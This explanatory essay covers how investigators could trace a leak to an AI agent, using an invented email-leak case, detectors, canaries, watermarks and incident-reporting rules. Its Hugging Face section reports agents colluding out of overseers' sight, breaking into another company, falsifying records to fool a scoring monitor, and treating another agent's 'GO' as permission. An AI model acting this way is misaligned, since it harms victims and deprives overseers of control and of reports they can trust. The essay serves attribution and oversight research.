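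Those differences might help to train a detector, but Jaidka and Ahmed found them in comments they already knew came from AI. Methods that link accounts would have had little evidence to use, because the 33 accounts in the released data spread their comments over 1,515 discussions and can rarely have appeared in the same one.

Statistical tests can miss obvious coordination. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed thousands of AI agents that had used a public wiki as a message board. The first test was faulty and reported coordination for the wrong reason. The corrected test did not show the coordination that was plain from the agents' messages.

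### When the crowd is real

None of these detectors can identify a misleading selection of true documents when real people spread it for their own reasons. In the invented case, once the three newspapers publish, nobody needs fake accounts, because reporters, opponents of the law and the company's smaller rivals share the emails as genuine and newsworthy. A detector would be correct to find nothing suspicious about those people, even though the selection of emails is misleading.

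If fake accounts did help spread the story, they would be hard to identify. One test used by Iannucci and colleagues compares each account's timing with everyone else's response to the same item, so that genuine users who rush to share big news do not count as coordinated. This also removes much of the evidence against any fake accounts that share the news at the same time.

Detectors may also flag people whom a campaign has merely convinced. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels repeated a campaign's story after seeing it. In each run of one campaign, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 channels, including 11 that had repeated the story in this way. The target of a leak could cite such false alarms as proof that public anger was fake.

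Even real coordination around a leak would be weak evidence of who was behind it. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts in under two years. With so many coordinated accounts active, some of their operators might spread any big story for their own reasons. The people who spread the Macron files in 2017 were probably not the people who had stolen them.

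Supporting accounts may not have affected the spread much. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election, but estimated that in several state-backed campaigns such accounts could spread a message at least as well as the best-connected users. Neither finding involved a leak that newspapers had already put on their front pages.

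The best evidence therefore probably comes from the beginning, before genuine readers do most of the sharing. For the Macron leak, researchers could reconstruct the first 90 minutes because the files appeared on public websites. The agent in the invented case sent its emails privately to three newspapers, so the only records of the first contact are on the company's server and in three reporters' inboxes. Three messages are too few for a method that needs ten posts from each account.

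Timing helps little with so few messages. Suppose an AI agent would contact all three newspapers within the same minute 90% of the time, and a human leaker would do so 50% of the time, since anyone can put three addresses on one email. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so seeing this timing would raise the probability that the leaker is an AI from one in 1,000 to about 1.8 in 1,000.

The reporters could learn more by comparing what they received. If the source had told each newspaper a different story about who it was, or given each a different set of emails chosen to suit its readers, that would be good evidence of a planned release, though a careful human could plan one too. But reporters promise to protect their sources, and with six days until the vote, each newspaper would be trying to publish first.

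## Can a release be traced to an AI system?

If the company in the invented case admitted that its AI agent sent the 400 emails, the admission would not show whether a person wanted them sent. An investigator has to find out which account or machine acted, which model produced the actions, who operated the model, and whether anyone told it to act.

Investigators of cyberattacks face similar questions. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that the kind of attribution people need depends on how they plan to use it. The company's technicians can cut off the agent as soon as they know which account it used. Members of parliament would want to know whether somebody had set out to change their vote. Lin notes that naming the party ultimately responsible is partly a legal and political judgment.

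| Question | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which account or machine acted? | Server and login records | The company and its mail provider |
| Which model produced the actions? | Records of calls to the model, or else text detectors, watermarks and fingerprints | The company and the model's provider, though anyone with a text can run a detector |
| Who operated it? | Account registrations, payments and agent identifiers | The model's provider |
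| Did anyone tell it to? | Instructions, the agent's written reasoning and reruns | The operator and the model's provider |

### Matching an act to an account

The victim of an AI agent's actions can see what the agent did, and the model's provider can see which account was using the model, but neither can easily connect the two. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR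 urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised body, such as the police, plants a distinctive item, called a canary, where the agent will read it and notes the time. The canary can be as simple as a made-up reference number. The model's provider then searches its logs for that period and finds the account whose agent read the canary. In their tests, a search found every such number that reached the model.

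An operator who doesn't want to be found may strip out odd numbers, so they also tested canaries made of several ordinary features, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. With five features planted, the results were:

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Simulated conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 64 |
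| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 27 |

Even with a likelihood ratio of 64, about 150 conversations would match by accident if the provider searched a period with 10,000 under way. A stricter version with nine features wrongly matched 0.2% of conversations, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked ones. Either version gives the provider a list of accounts to investigate. Operators who knew about the method and tried to defeat it could cut the share of marked conversations found by the five-feature version to 19%, although their countermeasures also tended to make their agents worse at their jobs.

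In the invented case, a reporter could reply to her source and include a made-up reference number. If the agent was still sorting the company's mail, it would read the reply, and the number would appear in the model provider's logs. But the provider would search them only at the request of an authorised body such as the police, so the reporter would have to help the police look for her own source. The method also fails if the agent is no longer reading messages or if the operator runs the model on its own computers.

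### What text detectors can and can't tell

Detectors of AI-written text have become very accurate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested them on 36,427 documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but most of the test documents came from public collections, so others can repeat the test.

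Error rates are higher on less tidy material. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had judged human, though AI may have written some of those. In a smaller sample, it recognised AI prose only 79% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that also counting the "mixed" and less confident verdicts of GPTZero, another detector, raised its false-alarm rate about tenfold. Detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), older versions of Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram's verdict was AI and GPTZero's was human.

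Identifying which model wrote a text is harder than recognising that AI wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right developer for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts by eight other developers' models. It identified the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, perhaps because its developer had trained it on Claude's output. An investigator who concluded from a text's style that Claude had written it could therefore blame the wrong company.

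None of this helps trace the release of the 400 emails. The agent passed on the managers' emails unaltered, so a detector would correctly classify most of them as human-written, but that wouldn't show who picked them. The detector might also correctly flag a few as AI-written, because the agent's normal job includes drafting replies for staff, which would only show that some managers let the agent write their mail.

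The only new text in the release is whatever note came with the emails. A detector could probably tell whether AI wrote it, but a human source might use a chatbot to polish it or disguise their style. The note could also expose a human source. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of research papers from the text alone. An employee who has published a lot under her own name may be easier to identify from a cover note than an AI agent.

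### Watermarks, fingerprints and identifiers

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's writing. In the most common kind, which Chocron and colleagues describe, the software divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and nudges the model towards the green one. Anyone with the key to the lists can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, and would use 140 or more by chance less than once in 100 million texts. In a 30-word cover note, the same share, 21 or more out of 30, would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

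Rewording can destroy this kind of watermark. A watermark also identifies at most the model, which thousands of customers may share. The managers' emails would have no watermark because no model wrote them.

A fingerprint identifies a model from how it behaves. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a program analyzing how agents used a web browser picked the right model about ten times as often as chance. It chose from a list of models it had already analyzed, and was less reliable with models that were not on the list. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a similar method, in which an auditor gives the agent test inputs and records how it uses its tools. Both methods require access to the agent, either to watch it work or to test it. In the invented case, the company has that access, but it already knows which model it pays for.

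Identifiers would reduce the need for this detective work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, linked to the person or organisation it works for, and logging each of the copy's actions under that identifier. Separate identifiers matter because a company may run hundreds of identical agents, only one of which sent the emails. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described such schemes as at an early stage, with no way yet to tell whether they would work at scale.

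Identifiers could also threaten people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that hides an agent's owner from the businesses the agent deals with and reveals the owner only to a lawful authority. That would hide a whistleblower's identity from the company their agent exposed, but not from the government.

Even a good identifier might not reach the reporter. If the agent wrote to her from an ordinary mailbox, she would see only an email address.

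### How analysts grade confidence

Intelligence agencies usually state how likely a conclusion is separately from their confidence in it, which depends on the quality of their sources. In January 2017, the CIA, FBI and National Security Agency all judged that Russia's government had tried to help Trump's chances by discrediting Clinton. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgment, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

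Governments seldom share such gradings when they publicly blame someone. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few cases. Without one, readers can't tell whether a government is nearly certain or making a good guess.

Analysts also have to consider that the evidence may be a false flag, planted to implicate someone else. Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, contained a hidden file header that matched earlier malware by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that the header did not fit the rest of the file, and concluded that someone had copied it to frame Lazarus.

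A clue that anyone could fake should therefore count for little. Analysts give more weight to mistakes that a forger would not think to imitate, and to evidence from several sources that one person could not have tampered with. They may also grade each part of a campaign separately. *Attributing digital covert action*, for example, attributes one part of the 2015 Saudi operation to Iranian intelligence and leaves the rest open. Its notes also cite a British and American warning that the hacking group Turla had exploited an Iranian group's operations to reach more victims, so finding Iranian hackers' tools does not prove that Iranians were using them.

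An AI agent is convenient to blame for a leak. An employee who wanted to leak emails could tell an agent to send them, then delete the instruction, leaving a record in which the agent seems to have acted alone.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for adding a new clue:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the clue, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. If an agent sends one leak in 1,000, as before, the prior odds that an agent sent the emails are 1 to 999. The clue here is that a detector flags the reporter's cover note as AI-written, which it would do 97% of the time if an agent had sent the emails.

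The detector would also flag a note that a human source had used a chatbot to write. If one human source in ten does that, the detector would flag about 9.7% of notes from human sources. The likelihood ratio is then 97% divided by 9.7%, or 10, so a flag raises the chance that an agent sent the emails from 0.1% to about 1%. If half of human sources used chatbots, the ratio would be only 2.

A more accurate detector would hardly change this, because it would still only test whether AI wrote the note, and the reporter wants to know whether AI sent the emails.

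Multiplying ratios works only if the clues are independent. Two entries in the same log are not independent if whoever altered one could have altered the other.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best test so far of what investigators can learn from inside a company came after the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

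OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had already worked out that the agents were its own, so the investigation did not test whether outsiders could trace an attack back to a company. It is much better evidence on whether anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed only one specific method for each exercise, and the investigators found no human order to carry out the attack. But the agents gave each other assignments, and an agent in such a group can act on instructions that no person gave. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments and had some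 influence, directly or through others, on nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random.

Wijk and colleagues also changed the accepted account of the motive. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises, whereas The Decoder had reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. The agents had already worked out the answers but believed that a program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool it. No such program existed, so an outsider who inferred the motive from what would have helped the agents would probably have got it wrong.

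Because of this belief, agents also tried to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that the agent had disguised as something else. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the scoring program, not people. The researchers could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications. An investigator in the invented case would likewise have to consider whether the agent had subtly falsified its log, as well as whether an employee had edited it.

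### The limits of six days inside

OpenAI chose which transcripts the investigators received. It first gave them about 285 that matched signs of the break-in. When they asked for more, it gave them a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped the first. OpenAI found these by searching for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

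Until the third visit, the investigators thought a word that appeared throughout the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was actually an agent's name. If they had stopped after the two planned days, parts of their account would have been wrong.

They could not run the unreleased model, so they could not test whether it would do the same again. They also had far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

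The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to keep developers willing to invite outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

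### The dispute over what it meant

People who accepted these facts still disagreed about what they meant, as Rao recounts in an AI-assisted essay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilisation with leaders and sacrifices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the attack was what theorists of AI risk had predicted. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to attributing human feelings to agents, and the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that talk of "rogue" AI distracted from OpenAI's badly secured systems.

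Rao thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they came up with an ultimate goal of their own. That seems right. The agents were trying to pass the exercises OpenAI had set, and even their most elaborate projects served that aim. In the terms of the invented case, these were agents going beyond their instructions on a very large scale.

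Rao also suggests a way to test whether an agent's written reasoning reveals its motive. Researchers could change the reasoning, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Some reasoning at OpenAI did seem to affect what agents did. Rao cites an agent that recognised the attack as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission.

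### Who holds the records and who has to report

Outsiders learned this much only because OpenAI gave them access. Developers have been slower to disclose other incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

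The main reporting rules at the end of November 2026, as Fischer and Presta describe them, were:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
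| European Union's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report AI incidents. In October 2026, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. The task force then put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

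The state laws define incidents narrowly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met their threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Even in the EU, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the AI Act's definition of an incident centres on outcomes such as death, serious property damage and violations of fundamental rights.

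A leak of 400 genuine emails would be even less likely to count, because nobody died or lost property. These rules apply to developers of powerful models, and the company in the invented case only uses one. If the emails contained personal information, the company might have to tell a data-protection authority, but that duty would not require it to explain why its agent had sent them.

GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions, and requirements to preserve specified data. Preserving data may matter most for a leak, because investigators cannot recover the agent's instructions if the company has already deleted the logs.

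METR has asked for more access than it got at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that independent reporting should also cover openly available models and the agents people build with them. There may be no provider that holds logs for these models and agents.

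### Putting the 400 emails through every test

The tests would tell investigators very different amounts depending on whether the company opened its records:

| Test | Without the company's logs | With the company's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Signatures can show that the emails are genuine, and replies may hint at missing messages | An auditor can compare the 400 with the full archive and measure the slant |
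| Spread | Reporters can compare what they received, and researchers can look for fake accounts | The exact times, recipients and any differences between the messages |
| Account or machine | The sender's address, if a reporter reveals it | The account and the session that sent the emails |
| Model | A guess from the cover note | The model's name and version |
| Operator | Often only a suspicion | The company, plus any outsider who logged in |
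| Instructions | Nothing, unless someone talks | What people told the agent, if the records are complete |

The reporter can learn only a little on her own. Suppose she starts from a chance of one in 1,000 that an AI agent sent the emails. The flagged cover note has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the emails' arrival at the three newspapers within the same minute has a ratio of 1.8. If these clues are independent, their combined ratio is 18, which raises the chance to about 1.8%. That is still too low to justify printing that an AI system leaked the emails.

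Now suppose the company shows her a log of the agent sending the emails. If the agent did send them, there is a 99% chance that the log would show it. If a person leaked them some other way, the log would look like this only if somebody had faked it to blame the agent. If logs are faked in one of every 1,000 such leaks, the chance that the agent sent the emails rises to about 95%. If they are faked in one of every 100, the chance is only 64%. A copy of the log from the model's provider would help a great deal, because someone at the company could not easily have changed both copies.

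The log would not settle why the agent sent them. Say investigators who are sure the agent did it begin by giving a 60% chance that an employee used it as a tool, 35% that it went beyond its instructions, and 5% that it pursued an aim of its own. They then find the press officer's vague request for publicity and no order to send emails. Later they give fresh copies of the agent unrelated jobs on the same server, and one of these also leaks messages that damage the law. With invented but plausible probabilities for each finding, their beliefs would change like this:

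| Explanation | At first | Chance of finding only the vague request | After the logs | Chance of a leak in the rerun | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee used the agent as a tool | 60% | 5% | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| The agent went beyond its instructions | 35% | 90% | 90% | 2% | 67% |
| The agent pursued its own aim | 5% | 10% | 1% | 50% | 27% |

An agent with its own aim is 25 times as likely to leak in the rerun as one that was overdoing the press officer's request, but the second is still the better explanation. More reruns could change that, as could similar leaks from other companies' agents. To rerun the agent, investigators would need the same version of the model, which its provider might have replaced.

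They would also need far more than the six days before the vote. Even with a cooperative company and about $400,000 worth of free computing, Wijk and colleagues didn't publish their report until August 26, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.
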